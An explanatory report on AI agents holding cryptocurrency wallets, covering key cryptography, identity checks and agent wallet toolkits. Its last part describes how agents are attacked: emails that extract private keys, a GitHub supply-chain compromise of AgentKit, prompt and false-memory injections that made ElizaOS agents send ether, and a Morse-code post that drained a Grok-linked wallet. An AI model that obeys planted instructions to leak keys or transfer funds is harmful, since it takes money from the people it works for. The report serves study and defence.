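# Self-custodial cryptocurrency wallets held by AI agents: money without an identity check

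## Why can a program open a crypto wallet without proving who it is?

A cryptocurrency wallet is software for managing private keys, the secret numbers that authorise spending on a blockchain. In some wallets, a company keeps the keys for its customers. In a self-custodial wallet, the user controls them instead. Users now include AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) reports that the number of agents using cryptocurrency exploded in a single year.

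A program can open a self-custodial wallet without proving who it is because opening one amounts to choosing a very large random number, and nobody has to approve the choice. A bank, by contrast, has to identify a customer before it opens an account, and a program has no legal identity to show.

### A ledger without a bank

A public blockchain is a record of payments that anyone can read. Many computers, called nodes, keep matching copies of it and group new payments into blocks. Each block contains a digital fingerprint of the block before it, so changing an old payment would break every fingerprint that follows. Bitcoin was the first such system. Ethereum, which came later, also stores and runs programs called smart contracts.

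The design addresses an old problem with digital money. Data is easy to copy, so the owner of a digital coin could send it to two people. A bank prevents this by checking each payment against its own books. In 2008, Nakamoto's *Bitcoin* proposed doing this without a bank, by announcing every payment publicly. If all the nodes receive every payment and agree on the order, they can reject the second attempt to spend a coin. Nodes have no customer files or specimen signatures, so they use cryptographic keys to check that an instruction to pay came from whoever controls the money.

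### From a random number to an address

A private key is a whole number picked at random. You can make one by tossing a coin 256 times and writing down the results, according to *Chapter 4. Cryptography* in O'Reilly's Ethereum textbook. The wallet's public key and address are calculated from that number.

The program then computes the public key from the private key, using arithmetic on an elliptic curve. The curve is a set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation, together with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Bitcoin and Ethereum use the curve secp256k1, which Certicom Research's *SEC 2* (2010) defines by the equation y² = x³ + 7. The arithmetic is modular, which means that each operation keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed prime number. The standard also fixes a starting point, G. The public key K is the private key k times G, meaning the sum of k copies of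 G.

The real prime has 78 digits. O'Reilly's *Chapter 4. Keys, Addresses*, from a textbook on Bitcoin, illustrates the same equation with the prime 17, which is small enough to work by hand. The point G = (1, 5) lies on this curve because 5² = 25 and 1³ + 7 = 8 both leave the remainder 8 when divided by 17. NIST's *Discrete Logarithm-based Cryptography* (2023), a US government standard, gives the formulas for adding points. Doubling a point (x, y) on this curve uses the slope λ = 3x²/(2y). The new x is λ² − 2x, and the new y is λ(x − new x) − y.

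The slope λ at G is 3/10. Dividing by 10 modulo 17 is the same as multiplying by 12, because 10 × 12 = 120, which is 1 modulo 17. So λ = 3 × 12 = 36, which is 2 modulo 17. The new x is 4 − 2 = 2. The new y is 2 × (1 − 2) − 5 = −7, which is 10 modulo 17. So 2G = (2, 10).

Adding G once more uses the slope between the two points, (10 − 5)/(2 − 1) = 5. Then x = 25 − 1 − 2 = 22, which leaves 5, and y = 5 × (1 − 5) − 5 = −25, which is 9 modulo 17. So 3G = (5, 9), and the private key 3 gives the public key (5, 9). Carrying on in the same way produces every key pair that this starting point allows:

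| Private key | Public key |
|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 5) |
| 2 | (2, 10) |
| 3 | (5, 9) |
| 4 | (12, 1) |
| 5 | (12, 16) |
| 6 | (5, 8) |
| 7 | (2, 7) |
| 8 | (1, 12) |

The ninth multiple is the curve's equivalent of zero, and after it the list repeats. Anyone who sees the public key (5, 9) can find the private key by going down eight rows. On secp256k1 the list has about 1.16 × 10^77 rows. Software can still compute a public key from a private key quickly, because it can double repeatedly (2G, 4G, 8G and so on) and reach any row in roughly 500 steps at most. There is no such shortcut for finding the private key from the public key. Certicom Research put the work for a curve of this size at about 2^128 operations, or 3 × 10^38. That is less work than trying every key, the comparison O'Reilly's textbooks make, but still far beyond existing computers.

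An address is a short string computed from the public key. Ethereum software runs the key through a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length string and can't feasibly be reversed, then keeps the last 20 bytes of the output. The owner gives this address, written as 0x followed by 40 characters, to anyone who wants to pay them.

Spending requires a digital signature, which proves knowledge of the private key without disclosing it. Bitcoin accepts Schnorr signatures, which can be shown on the toy curve. (Ethereum's ordinary accounts use a different formula, ECDSA, based on the same principle.) The holder of private key 3 picks a fresh secret number, say 4, and publishes 4G = (12, 1). Hashing that point with the payment details and the public key gives another number, say 2. The holder then publishes 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which is 1 modulo 9, the length of the cycle in the table. Anyone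 can check the signature by computing 1 × G and comparing it with (12, 1) + 2 × (5, 9). Both equal (1, 5), and the check doesn't require the private key. With numbers of real size, changing the amount or the recipient changes the hash, and the two sides no longer match.

### Why there is no register of keys

None of these steps involves a second party. Key generation happens offline, without any contact with the Ethereum network, as O'Reilly points out. Creating an account of this kind costs nothing, according to *Ethereum accounts*, a page of Ethereum's official documentation. The network has no list of names to reserve, and an address has no entry in the ledger until someone sends money to it.

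Two users are extremely unlikely to get the same Ethereum account, even without a registry to prevent it, because there are 2^160 possible addresses, about 1.5 × 10^48. If a trillion were already in use, the chance that the next one matched any of them would be less than one in 10^36. There are far more possible private keys than addresses, so in principle some 10^28 keys lead to each address, but nobody has a practical way to find a second key for a given address.

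The argument holds only if the number is truly random. People and the simple random functions built into most programming languages produce guessable numbers, so O'Reilly's textbooks say to use a generator designed for cryptography. Operating systems supply one, and a program can call it as easily as a person can. Base, a blockchain developed by the exchange Coinbase, tells developers that an agent could make its own private key when prompted to. The method works, but Base advises against it as unsafe because the key would then be in the agent's conversation record.

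Because a private key of 64 random characters is awkward to copy, most wallet software also offers a recovery phrase, usually 12 or 24 ordinary words from a fixed list of 2,048. The words encode the original random number plus a few extra bits that catch copying errors. Twelve words carry 128 bits of randomness. Any compatible wallet can recalculate the same private keys, often many of them, from the phrase. This makes the phrase a complete backup, but anyone who reads it can spend the money. If every copy of both the key and the phrase is lost, no company can issue a replacement, and the funds can never be moved.

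### What happens in a transfer

To pay another Ethereum address for data, an agent's software writes a message with the recipient's address, the amount, the highest fee it will pay and a counter that goes up by one with each payment. The message has no field for a name. The software signs the message and sends it to any node, which passes it on to other nodes. They check that the signature matches the sending address, that the balance covers the payment and that the counter is the next number in sequence. The counter check prevents anyone from reusing a signed message.

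A validator, a participant who has locked up ether (Ethereum's own currency) as a deposit, then adds the payment to a block, and the other nodes update their copies of the ledger. The fee rations the limited space in each block. Ethereum destroys part of it and the validator keeps the rest. A payment incurs the fee only if it enters a block, but still incurs it if the payment then fails, as Base's *Fees, Ordering, and Lifecycle* explains for that network. Ethereum's fee must be paid in ether, so an ordinary account that holds only some other token cannot move it until ether arrives or someone else pays the fee.

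A Bitcoin payment becomes harder to reverse as more blocks are added after it. Computers compete to add blocks by doing calculations that take a lot of computing power, and nodes follow the chain that took the most computation to build. To reverse a payment, an attacker must secretly build a rival chain and overtake the public one. Nakamoto calculated that an attacker with a tenth of the network's computing power has about a 20% chance of succeeding when one block has followed the payment's own, and a 0.02% chance after six. If the attacker has 30% of the power, the recipient must wait for 24 blocks to reduce the risk below 0.1%. On Ethereum, validators vote on blocks instead. Once enough of them have backed a block in successive rounds, reversing it would make the validators responsible forfeit deposits worth billions of dollars.

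After that, nobody can reverse the payment, and the money can return only if the recipient signs a new transfer. This was deliberate. Nakamoto argued that banks cannot offer completely final payments because they have to mediate disputes, and that merchants demand more information from customers than they would otherwise need because payments can be reversed. Final payment removes one commercial reason to ask who is paying, but it also leaves the payer no way to reverse a mistake. Marino and Juels cite an agent named Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip someone $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000.

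Much of the money that agents use is in stablecoins rather than bitcoin or ether, whose prices swing. A stablecoin is a token that a company issues and promises to keep at the value of a currency, usually the US dollar, by holding reserves against it. On Ethereum, a smart contract records how many tokens belong to each address. A holder moves them with the same key and the same kind of signature as ether. Unlike ether, stablecoins have an issuer, which can build a power to freeze balances into the contract.

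### Who holds the key

A person or program that "has" cryptocurrency holds the key to it. The funds themselves stay on the ledger, as *Ethereum accounts* explains. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, compares the key to a bearer asset, which belongs in practice to whoever holds it. By contrast, an online service can cancel the passwords that software normally uses to reach it, or limit what they permit.

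In a custodial wallet, such as an account at an exchange, the company holds the private key and the customer has a login and a claim on the company, much like with a bank account. The company can reset a lost password, refuse a payment or close the account, and it may move money between two customers in its own books without using the blockchain. With a self-custodial wallet, the user signs transactions directly. No company can refuse to sign, and none can help after a theft or a lost key. Controlling the wallet does not settle who legally owns the funds. The legal owner may well be the person or company that runs the agent.

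### What an identity check is, and whom it binds

The law requires banks, exchanges and similar firms to verify a customer's identity before serving them, a check known in finance as "know your customer" or KYC. An individual typically has to provide a name, a date of birth, an address and an official document. A company has to show its registration and name the people who control it. Software can fill in the forms, but the customer they identify has to be a person or an organisation.

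Identity checks are the duty of firms, and a program can generate a wallet's key without becoming any firm's customer. As Marino and Juels describe the US rules, financial institutions must identify their customers and use what they know to stop dangerous transactions. This works for ordinary money because nearly everyone has to hold and move it through such institutions. On a blockchain, regulators have aimed similar requirements at the places where a firm is still involved, which are custodial wallets and the on-ramps and off-ramps that exchange bank money for cryptocurrency and back. The protocol, the set of rules that the nodes run, requires a valid signature and enough money to cover the payment.

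Marino and Juels argue that the usual financial controls are unworkable on blockchains by design. This is close to right for ether or bitcoin in a self-custodial wallet, but too strong for stablecoins. Marino and Juels partly concede this when they note that stablecoin issuers can block addresses.

The absence of an identity check does not make the user anonymous either. Bitcoin and Ethereum are pseudonymous. Each address works like a pen name, and its transactions are permanently public. Anyone can look up an address and see its balance and every payment in or out, including the amounts, the times and the addresses on the other side. Nakamoto compared this to a stock exchange's tape, which reports each trade without naming the parties, and suggested using a new key pair for every payment to make it harder to link payments to the same owner. Nakamoto acknowledged that a payment drawing on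 several addresses would still reveal their common owner. An agent that uses only one Ethereum address reveals more, because its whole financial history is recorded under that address. If an exchange that knows its customer's name has ever sent money to the address, it can connect that name to all of the address's past and future payments.

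## What do agent wallet toolkits do, and do they bring identity back?

A language model with a private key still needs other software to turn its text into a transaction, get it signed and send it to a node. Several companies now supply this software, and most of their toolkits put the company between the agent and its key. The company usually asks for an email address, which is much less than a bank would ask for, but it can refuse a payment.

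### How AgentKit connects a model to a key

Coinbase released AgentKit, a code library for developers, in November 2024. Its two main parts are wallet providers and action providers. A wallet provider either holds the private key or connects to a service that holds it. Coinbase requires wallet providers for Ethereum-type networks to include functions that sign a message, send a transaction and wait for the network to confirm it. An action provider is a bundle of tools, which are operations the model can request by name. Each tool has a plain English description and a list of the inputs it needs. The model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs, ordinary code carries out the operation, and the result goes back to the model as text.

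By default, an AgentKit agent can look up its wallet's details, check a balance and transfer funds. Developers can add dozens of other tools, including Coinbase's tools for swapping tokens, borrowing against collateral, launching a new token, posting on Twitter, renting graphics processors and running commands on a remote server.

The model can call only the tools that the developer has installed. Some further limits are only advice to the model, which can influence its choice of tool but can't block a call. For example, one tool pays automatically through x402, a protocol for stablecoin payments inside a web request. According to its description, the model should use it only when explicitly told to skip the confirmation step.

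### One payment, from prompt to confirmation

Suppose a user asks an agent to send 10 USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by Circle, to a particular address. The agent's software passes the request to the model along with the tool descriptions. The model first calls get_erc20_token_address with the symbol "USDC" to get the address of the smart contract that keeps the USDC balances (ERC-20 is the standard format for tokens on Ethereum). It may also check that the wallet has at least 10 USDC. Then it calls the transfer tool with the contract's address, the amount and the recipient.

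Ordinary code handles the remaining steps. The USDC contract records amounts in millionths of a dollar, so the code converts 10 to 10,000,000. It then writes a transaction addressed to the USDC contract, with an ether amount of zero and an instruction to move 10,000,000 units to the recipient. The wallet provider adds the fee and the payment counter, and obtains a signature. If the key is on the same machine, the library computes the signature there. If Coinbase holds the key, the provider sends the unsigned transaction and the developer's credentials to Coinbase's servers, which sign the transaction.

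Once a node has the transaction, the provider uses the transaction hash, a string that identifies the payment, to check whether a block includes it yet. By default, AgentKit checks ten times a second and stops after two minutes. Stopping doesn't cancel the payment, which may still enter a block later. If the payment goes through, the tool returns a line of text with the hash, and the model sends the user a message that the money has arrived.

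The private key never appears in the conversation. But the model supplied the contract, the amount and the recipient, and the signature is valid even if those don't match what the user wanted.

### Hosted keys and local keys

By default, an AgentKit agent doesn't keep a private key on the developer's machine. According to Coinbase's *Wallet Management*, the default wallet provider needs an API key (a login for programs), a matching secret and a separate wallet secret. Developers get all three from the portal of the Coinbase Developer Platform, the company's service for programmers. They need the wallet secret to sign transactions, according to Coinbase's *CDP SDK*. A program with these credentials can spend the money, as it could with a private key, but Coinbase issues them and can stop accepting them.

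AgentKit also accepts a key that the developer already has. In the Python version, EthAccountWalletProvider needs only a private key and the network's ID number. The TypeScript version has ViemWalletProvider for the same purpose, and SolanaKeypairWalletProvider for Solana, another blockchain. None of them requires a Coinbase account, so a developer can download the library and generate a random number to use as the key. Transfers don't depend on Coinbase, though some optional tools do, such as swaps through Coinbase's own trading service.

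The smart wallet, a smart contract that holds funds and is controlled by an owner's key, falls between these two designs. The developer can keep that key on their own machine, but AgentKit's provider for these wallets still requires Coinbase credentials, so in practice the developer can depend on a company to use the wallet. The provider can also connect to a service that pays network fees, so the agent doesn't need to hold ether.

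Holding a key locally also doesn't mean the agent controls it. In Coinbase's examples, the program reads the key from an environment variable, a setting on the machine that runs it. Anyone who administers that machine can read the key too. The wallet is therefore self-custodial for the developer, and the agent uses it.

### What a developer has to disclose

Developers need to do little to get credentials from Coinbase. According to Coinbase's *Getting started*, they verify an email address with a code, set up two-factor login with a phone number and give the API key a nickname. Base tells new users that the key is free. Coinbase's examples run on a test network with worthless tokens, but a developer can switch to real money by changing one setting.

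Coinbase requires more checks for products it considers custodial. According to Coinbase's *Initial setup*, developers can go live immediately with its non-custodial services, with "no business verification". For custodial services, where Coinbase holds or moves the money, developers must supply documents such as incorporation certificates, information about the company's owners and proof of address.

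An email address and a phone number may well lead an investigator to a person, but they are not equivalent to a bank's identity check. The non-custodial sign-up doesn't require a passport or a company registration.

The label "non-custodial" determines whether Coinbase asks for company documents, but Coinbase applies it inconsistently. *Wallet Management* describes AgentKit's default as a "non-custodial wallet". The Python library identifies the same default as a Server Wallet, and in a guide written for AI agents, Coinbase recommends Server Wallets to users who want "backend-controlled or custodial wallets".

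### Wallets that open with an email address

AgentKit is for developers building an application. On 11 February 2026, Coinbase launched Agentic Wallets, which give an existing agent a wallet without any programming. According to *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026), the private keys stay in Coinbase's secure enclaves. These are hardware-isolated parts of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not meant to read.

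To open a wallet, the user or the agent enters an email address and then the six-digit code that Coinbase sends to it. Coinbase's *Quickstart* promises a working wallet in under two minutes. The agent can then send USDC, swap tokens and pay for web services with one-line commands. The user can cap spending per payment and per session, and the agent can't change the caps. With Coinbase's example caps of $0.05 per payment and $5.00 per session, an agent could make 100 payments of the maximum size in a session. Coinbase also checks every transfer against US sanctions lists and blocks prohibited ones before they reach the blockchain.

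Coinbase gives three different accounts of who is in charge of this wallet. *Agentic Wallet CLI* calls it a "self-custody wallet controlled by the agent", while *Agentic Wallet* calls it "Coinbase-managed". The company's FAQ tells users that "you control" the wallet through the email code and that Coinbase has no custody of the funds.

The login procedure is clearer evidence than the labels. The wallet belongs, in effect, to whoever can read the inbox. Coinbase advises users who lose access to their email to recover it through their email provider. It tells agents that they can read the login code directly if they have access to the user's email, and should otherwise ask the user for it. An agent with an inbox can therefore log in with no person present.

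Coinbase now recommends a different product, Wallet MCP, to developers who want to give an agent a wallet. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to outside tools.) According to Coinbase's *Wallet MCP*, the assistant prepares a payment, but the user must approve it in the Coinbase Wallet app before any money moves. This puts a person back into each payment but does not check that person's identity. Coinbase acknowledges that the product suits larger purchases better than streams of small ones, because every paid request needs a new approval.

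### Circle's divided key

Circle's agent wallets also open with an email address and a one-time code. After the login, Circle creates wallets on every blockchain it supports. The agent can then operate them for 28 days before somebody has to log in again, up from seven days in May 2026.

Circle's advice about email has become stricter. In May, it simply told users that an agent with access to their inbox could log in for them and perform all wallet operations. More recently, it has warned users never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email. Anyone who can read the emailed login code can also change the wallet's spending policies, so those policies can't restrain an agent that can read it. Coinbase presents the same access as a convenience, although in the MCP version of its wallet the user sets the spending caps by hand in the wallet's own window.

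Circle protects the key differently from Coinbase. It uses multi-party computation (MPC) to split each private key into two shares, and a signature requires both. On the toy curve from the previous section, for example, private key 3 could be split into the shares 5 and 7, because 5 + 7 = 12, which is 3 modulo 9. Someone who sees only the 5 learns nothing about the key, because the other share could be any number from 0 to 8.

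The earlier example signed a payment with the secret number 4 and the hash 2, giving the signature 1. Two shareholders can produce the same signature without ever putting the key together. They choose the secret numbers 1 and 3, which add up to 4. The first computes 1 + 2 × 5 = 11, which is 2 modulo 9. The second computes 3 + 2 × 7 = 17, which is 8 modulo 9. The two results add up to 10, which is 1 modulo 9. Anyone checking the signature would see no difference. Ethereum's ordinary signatures can be shared on the same principle, but the procedure is more complicated.

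Circle's *Agent Wallets* concludes that the user retains custody, because Circle cannot move the funds alone. But if a signature needs both shares, the user can't move them alone either, so each can block the other. According to Circle's *Key management*, the key material for this type of wallet is on computers that Circle hosts, and the user has a credential that authorises its use. Circle also screens every transfer against sanctions before submitting it.

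### Keys that stay on the user's machine

Circle's software has a second mode that avoids this arrangement. Circle's *Command reference* describes a command that imports a private key or recovery phrase and saves it on the user's own computer. The file follows the Open Wallet Standard, a format from the payments company MoonPay that keeps keys in a local encrypted vault. These local wallets operate outside Circle's agent-wallet service. Circle's *Agent Platform Terms of Use* also distinguishes an "Agent Wallet" on Circle's infrastructure from an "External Wallet" that the user brings.

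MetaMask, which makes one of the most widely used self-custodial wallets for people, offers a similar choice in its Agent Wallet. The first mode, which MetaMask's *Architecture* calls a server wallet, keeps the keys in an enclave on a server. The user signs in with a QR code, a Google account or an email address, and sets limits on recipients, networks and the total that can leave the wallet in 24 hours.

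In Guard Mode, the recommended setting, the user must approve anything outside those limits. Beast Mode drops the limits and requires approval only when a scan flags a transaction as malicious or a contract as risky. Users who signed in with Google or email receive the approval request as an email link, so an agent that can read their inbox might be able to approve its own payments, the same weakness that Circle warns about.

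In MetaMask's other mode, the user supplies a recovery phrase. According to MetaMask's *CLI setup*, the keys stay under local control and signing happens on the user's machine. The software still submits the signed requests as jobs, so MetaMask may be able to delay or drop one, but it can't invalidate the signature or stop the user from using the phrase in another wallet.

### An agent on a customer's exchange account

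Coinbase's other product for agents, Coinbase for Agents, connects an agent to the user's existing Coinbase account. It launched on 11 June 2026 (Riley, *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money*, 2026). The agent can trade and pay for web services from the account's USDC balance, "without a separate wallet to create or fund", according to Coinbase. The user can confine the agent to a separate portfolio, where it can't see the user's other holdings. Coinbase monitors the agent's payments the same way it monitors any other payment on its platform.

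In November 2026 Coinbase added limits for these agents. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) lists a maximum size for each trade, a maximum volume over 24 hours and an automatic stop when the portfolio loses more than a chosen percentage. The limits run on Coinbase's servers, and changing them requires the user's password and second login step. An agent therefore can't raise its own limits, as The Paypers' *Coinbase adds Agent Controls for AI trading* notes.

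This is an ordinary custodial account with a new way to operate it. Nobody asks the agent for documents because the customer has already provided them.

### Which of these wallets are self-custodial?

The companies use "self-custody" and "non-custodial" mainly to mean that the company can't spend the money without the user. The definition in the previous section, which the last column of the table applies, also requires the user to be able to spend the money without the company.

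| Wallet | Who holds the key | What set-up asks for | Who else can refuse to sign | Key export | Self-custodial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentKit with a local key | The developer's machine | A private key | Nobody | The developer already has the key | Yes |
| AgentKit's default | Coinbase, in an enclave | A developer account, with an email address and phone number | Coinbase | Yes, through Coinbase | Only after export |
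| Coinbase Agentic Wallet | Coinbase, in an enclave | An email address and a one-time code | Coinbase | Not among the agent's commands, but Coinbase lets users of its embedded wallets export keys | Only after export |
| Coinbase for Agents | Coinbase | An existing exchange account | Coinbase | No | No |
| Circle agent wallet | Circle's computers, in two shares | An email address and a one-time code | Circle | Not through the agent, which never sees the shares | No |
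| MetaMask server wallet | A server's enclave | A QR code, Google or email login | MetaMask | None in MetaMask's description of this mode | No |
| MetaMask with the user's own phrase | The user's machine | A recovery phrase | Nobody | The user already has the phrase | Yes |
| Open Wallet Standard vault | The user's machine, encrypted | A private key or recovery phrase | Nobody | The user already has the key or phrase | Yes |

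Self-custody under the companies' weaker definition is still valuable, because a dishonest employee can't simply take the money if the enclave or divided key works as described. Coinbase claims that its enclaves make keys inaccessible "even to Coinbase". But the company could still refuse to sign with a key that its staff can't access. In the same announcement, Reppel and Nickerson claim "true self-custody" for Agentic Wallets and promise automatic blocking of high-risk payments, two features that are compatible only under the weaker definition.

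Coinbase's best argument is key export. Users of its embedded wallets, the type behind the MCP version of Agentic Wallets, can export their private keys. They can then sign a payment on their own machine and send it through any node, and Coinbase can't prevent it. However, export runs through Coinbase's service, so users have to do it while the company still accepts their login. It's also designed for a person to do, since Coinbase's *Import and export* describes a sealed browser frame that keeps the raw key away from the application's own code. Until someone exports the key, the agent's wallet works only with Coinbase's cooperation.

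### Which are free of identity checks?

Neither AgentKit with a local key nor a wallet in an Open Wallet Standard vault requires an account with a company, so both are fully free of identity checks. The keys in MetaMask's bring-your-own mode are just as free, because the user can create the recovery phrase elsewhere and use it without MetaMask's software.

AgentKit's default wallet, Agentic Wallets, Circle's agent wallets and MetaMask's server wallets don't ask for identity documents either. An emailed code shows only that a person or program can read an inbox, so Circle overstates its purpose by telling users it is there "to verify your identity". Coinbase's example login uses the address agent@mycompany.com.

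These products are still less open than they seem at sign-up. The company has a contact address for the wallet and can refuse to sign transactions. Coinbase and Circle also screen the payments. That gives them much of the power a bank has over a customer's payments, without knowing who the customer is.

Coinbase for Agents is the one toolkit that appears to skip the identity check but still depends on one. An agent can start trading after a single login, but the account belongs to a verified customer, and Coinbase can link everything the agent does to that person's name.

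Toolkits therefore bring back identity only when they connect to an account that already has it. More often they bring back a company that can refuse transactions, and even this is optional. AgentKit's free download includes both a default wallet and a local-key wallet, and a developer can switch between them by changing a few lines of code. Developers have good reasons to stay with the hosted default, including spending caps, sponsored fees and a key that the model can't leak. But Coinbase's screening applies only to wallets that depend on Coinbase to sign, and AgentKit doesn't require an agent to use one.

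## How do agents lose their keys or their money?

An agent's wallet can lose money through theft, trickery or error. A thief who copies the private key can spend the whole balance from any computer. An attacker without the key may trick the agent into signing a payment its owner didn't want. An agent can also send too much money, or send it to the wrong address, by mistake. The network accepts all of these payments because each has a valid signature.

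Much of the design of the wallet products in the previous section is meant to protect the key. But nobody has reported a stolen key in any of the three agent losses described below, which totaled more than $700,000 at the prices quoted at the time.

### How a key leaks

At each step of a task, an agent's software sends the model the instructions, the whole conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. If a private key appears in that text once, the software keeps sending it, and every system that handles the text can keep a copy. Base warns developers about logs, caches and middleware in particular.

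A private key can end up in logs, the records of prompts and replies that developers keep to find faults, or in caches, which hold recently used text so that a system doesn't have to process it again. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) adds the agent's long-term memory, the code it writes and its error messages to the places where secrets can end up. The paper covers passwords for online services, but a private key would spread in the same way. Someone who finds the key in an old log months later can still use it. The owner can protect the money only by moving it to a new address first.

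Middleware is software between the agent and the company that runs the model. Many agents use a router, a service that offers several companies' models through one connection. The router passes text in both directions, so it can read any key in that text. Even without the key, it could alter a reply, for example by changing the recipient of a payment. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that the agent can't tell whether it received the model's exact response or a substitute.

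Developers often keep the key out of the conversation but leave it in a plain file or an environment variable. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), who work on hardware security at Huawei, write in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* that any tool the agent can call can read the same files as the agent. An attacker can therefore send an email that tells the model to open the key file and repeat its contents. They report that such an email extracted private keys from OpenClaw, a widely used agent framework, in under five minutes in early 2026.

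They also tested this kind of attack on three models that could read a folder containing a key file. Planted instructions got the models to reveal the key in 8 of 36 attempts. The test probably overstates the risk in normal use, because the models had standing instructions to follow all instructions.

Developers also publish passwords and keys by accident. Kenney and colleagues cite a count by the security company GitGuardian, which found about 23.8 million of them in code made public on GitHub during 2024. The count doesn't show how many still worked.

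An attacker can also reach a key through the software the agent runs on. Agent frameworks depend on dozens of code packages that other people wrote and maintain. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes three ways to attack through packages: publishing one whose name resembles a popular package, stealing a maintainer's account, and putting a harmful update into a legitimate package. Harmful code in a package runs with the agent's permissions, so it can read a local key without fooling the model.

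Many agents also install skills, which are bundles of instructions and code that add an ability. In Base's guide, developers add wallets by installing skills from public code repositories. According to the survey, one malicious skill in a shared registry can reach every agent that installs skills automatically. The harm may be in the wording of the instructions, and checking that the file matches the published version won't reveal that.

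### The attack on AgentKit's code

In March 2025, an attacker gained the ability to change the source code of Coinbase's AgentKit. *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, by Gil, Hahami and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks, traces the attack back through three other software projects.

All four projects keep their code on GitHub, which can run automated jobs whenever somebody changes the code. The jobs often use ready-made components from other projects, and many hold access tokens, which work like passwords. The attacker stole a token from one project and used it to reach the next:

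1. In December 2024, the attacker proposed a malicious code change to SpotBugs, a tool for finding programming errors. An automated job ran the change and exposed a maintainer's token.
2. On 11 March 2025, the attacker used that token to add a throwaway account to SpotBugs' main repository. Two minutes later, this account started a job that stole the repository's secrets. They included the token of someone who also maintained reviewdog, a code-checking project.
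3. The attacker used the second token to alter a reviewdog component. A project called tj-actions relied on this component, and its own token leaked when the altered version ran.
4. AgentKit used a tj-actions component called changed-files in one of its automated jobs. The attacker wrote a version of the component aimed specifically at AgentKit, and by 15:10 UTC on 14 March had a token with write access to AgentKit's repository.

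With that access, the attacker might have been able to add harmful code to a library that some developers trust with their private keys. Gil and colleagues found that the attacker could not use Coinbase's secrets or publish packages. A Coinbase maintainer deleted the vulnerable job after a security report, and Coinbase told the researchers that the attack had not damaged AgentKit or any other Coinbase asset.

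Less than two hours after getting the AgentKit token, the attacker attacked everyone who used changed-files, a component in more than 23,000 repositories. The researchers don't know why the attacker switched from a quiet attack to such a conspicuous one. They think the attacker probably wanted to use AgentKit to reach further targets, but they found no proof that the attacker was interested in agents' wallets. No wallet is known to have lost money. The attack shows that an agent's key can depend on the security of projects its developer has never heard of, such as SpotBugs, which has nothing to do with cryptocurrency.

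### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something an agent reads, such as a web page or email, to make the agent follow them. This works because the model receives its owner's requests and outside material as one stream of text, and it can mistake the planted instructions for its owner's.

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can take an agent's money without learning its private key. The researchers tested ElizaOS, a framework whose bots collectively managed over $25 million. ElizaOS keeps private keys where the model can't read them. The researchers connected an ElizaOS agent to an Ethereum wallet and an account on the social network X, then replied to the agent on X and asked it to send 0.001 ether to an address they controlled. The agent did so, first on a test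 network and then on Ethereum with real money.

*SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025) describes ElizaOS components that calculate a risk score from a token's performance and market conditions, and block transactions that score badly. That score is little help in telling whether the owner asked for the payment.

Patlan and colleagues then put tags around text from X and told the model to treat everything inside them as data. This stopped the simple attack, so they tried planting the instructions in the agent's memory instead.

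### False memories

Patlan and colleagues write the agent's context at time t as c = (p, d, k, h), where p is what users ask, d is data from outside, k is fixed background knowledge and h is the stored history of earlier conversations. Ordinary prompt injection changes p or d, while memory injection changes h. The model has more reason to trust h because it appears to record what the agent has already done.

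ElizaOS kept one history for all its users and platforms. Researchers sent the agent a message on Discord, a chat service, that contained a fake record of earlier exchanges and ended with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. Later, a different user, who had never seen the planted text, made a legitimate request on X for the agent to transfer some ether. The software retrieved the fake record along with the real history, and the agent sent the ether to the attacker's address.

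In another test, the researchers wrote a false instruction directly into an agent's database, and the agent then redirected a valid transfer on a test network. An attacker would have to break into the database to do this, but there would be no suspicious message for the model to refuse.

The researchers measured success rates using 564 attacks and 135 multi-step tasks, such as transferring tokens, trading and voting on proposals. They tested four models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each attack had the same core wording as an ordinary prompt injection and as a false memory. The prompt injections also had a persuasive introduction with the user's name and the model's name, while the false memories had only a neutral line that attributed them to earlier tasks.

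Ordinary injections almost never worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but false memories succeeded 55.1% of the time against the strongest model. Telling the models to ask for confirmation before any payment helped much less against false memories than against ordinary injections. Some false memories claimed the user had already approved the action.

Extra training worked better. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on 2,199 blockchain requests with planted memories and 3,000 harmless requests. Successful attacks fell from 103 of 121 (85.1%) to 2 (1.7%). The tests used single-step tasks and the same kind of attack the model had trained on, so the result may not extend to longer tasks or new kinds of attack.

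Newer models may resist these attacks better, but their results vary. In Sambrook and Sovio's 2026 tests, three models followed planted instructions in 18.1% of attempts, while a fourth, Minimax-M27, did so in 1 of 48. A better model also would not fix ElizaOS's design flaw, which showed the model one person's planted text while it was serving another. Keeping a separate history for each user would have prevented this.

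### Two thefts by instruction

On 4 May 2026, an attacker took 3 billion DRB tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on X. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. The wallet came from Bankr, which creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it and makes transfers in response to posts on X. Base recommends Bankr as a wallet for trading agents.

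According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the attacker posted a message to Grok in Morse code. Grok translated it in a public reply, and the translation was a payment instruction addressed to Bankr's bot. The bot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens. The original post has since been deleted, so the Morse code detail comes from secondhand accounts, but the transfer is recorded on the blockchain.

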